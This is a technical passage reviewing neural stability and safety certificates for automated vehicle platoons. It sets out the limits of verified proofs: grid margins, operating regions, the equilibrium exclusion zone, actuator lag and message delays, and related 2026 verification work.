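The proof includes the limits on acceleration, which a linear test leaves out, because the program clips the network's command before the verifier examines it. But the proof holds only within a bounded operating region, and only if the cars stay there. Li and colleagues check this explicitly for single systems. In their version for disturbances, the region must contain every state whose score is at most the disturbance per step divided by the fraction by which scores decay. In the two-car example, this limit is 4. The conditions that Zhou and colleagues verify do not include this check.

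The vehicle model is also a network fitted to data, so the proof has to allow for its errors. Zhou and colleagues compare the model with the true response on a grid of states. They then assume a smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the true response can change between grid points. From this they calculate the margin by which the modelled cars must satisfy the inequality.

The margin can be large. It is about 0.45, even if the model is perfect at every grid point, when there are five inputs (the gap, the speed of both cars and a disturbance), the grid spacing is 0.1 in each, and the smoothness constants are 1 for the car, its model, the controller and the certificate. If the scores actually fall by 10 per cent per step and the certificate requires only 5 per cent, the spare 5 per cent covers this margin only where the score is above about 9. A grid ten times finer would reduce the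 margin to a tenth but need 100,000 times as many points.

All the scores are zero at the equilibrium, so no positive margin is possible there. A verifier therefore has to leave out a small area around the equilibrium, as Li and colleagues do for continuous-time systems. Close to the equilibrium, the proof can show only that deviations stay small.

For human drivers, the smoothness constant is mostly a guess, because nobody can measure a driver's response at every point on a grid. A driver who suddenly notices a hazard may brake far more abruptly than the constant allows.

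A certificate shared by every car also cannot cover steady driving at a speed other than its reference speed. Suppose the reference is 20 m/s, and a line of identical cars settles at 21 m/s with matching gaps. Every car's score then stays constant, but the inequality requires each score to fall by at least 5 per cent, so the condition fails even for well-tuned classical followers. The definition of sISS still permits this change of speed, because no car deviates more than the first. Zhou and colleagues do not give the size of the verified region for their platoon, so it is unclear how much ordinary driving the proof covers.

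All the results come from simulations in which the automated cars reach the commanded acceleration immediately and receive data without delay. The proof therefore does not cover the actuator lag and message delays that largely determine the safe headway in CACC.

### Work in 2026

The 2025 certificate also does not cover collisions. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) add a second function for each vehicle, a barrier function like those in safety filters. They train and verify both functions in a similar loop. Their simulated platoon has a leader and three followers that can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². The leader either varies its speed at random or repeats a recorded drive.

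The stability condition in the new work requires the platoon to settle but, unlike the earlier one, does not require each vehicle's gains to add up to less than 1. For example, it allows each car's score to decay at a rate of 1 per second while rising at twice the score of the car ahead. Such a platoon settles once the leader is steady, but the bound on a lasting deviation doubles with every car. The new certificate can therefore prove that a particular platoon settles without collisions, but not that it is string stable. A designer who wanted both guarantees would have to add the gain condition from the earlier work.

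General methods for verifying neural controllers are also improving. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose scores are positive by design, so the verifier only has to check that the scores decrease. The method then enlarges the certified region step by step. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains controllers so that any two nearby motions converge, and notes that exact verification becomes difficult with many state variables or deep networks.

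That difficulty matters for CACC, because a realistic model needs more variables than a gap and a speed for each car. With 20 values per input, a grid over five inputs has 3.2 million points. A model with actuator lag also needs the accelerations of both cars, which raises the number of points to 1.28 billion. Modeling late messages would add past values to the inputs.
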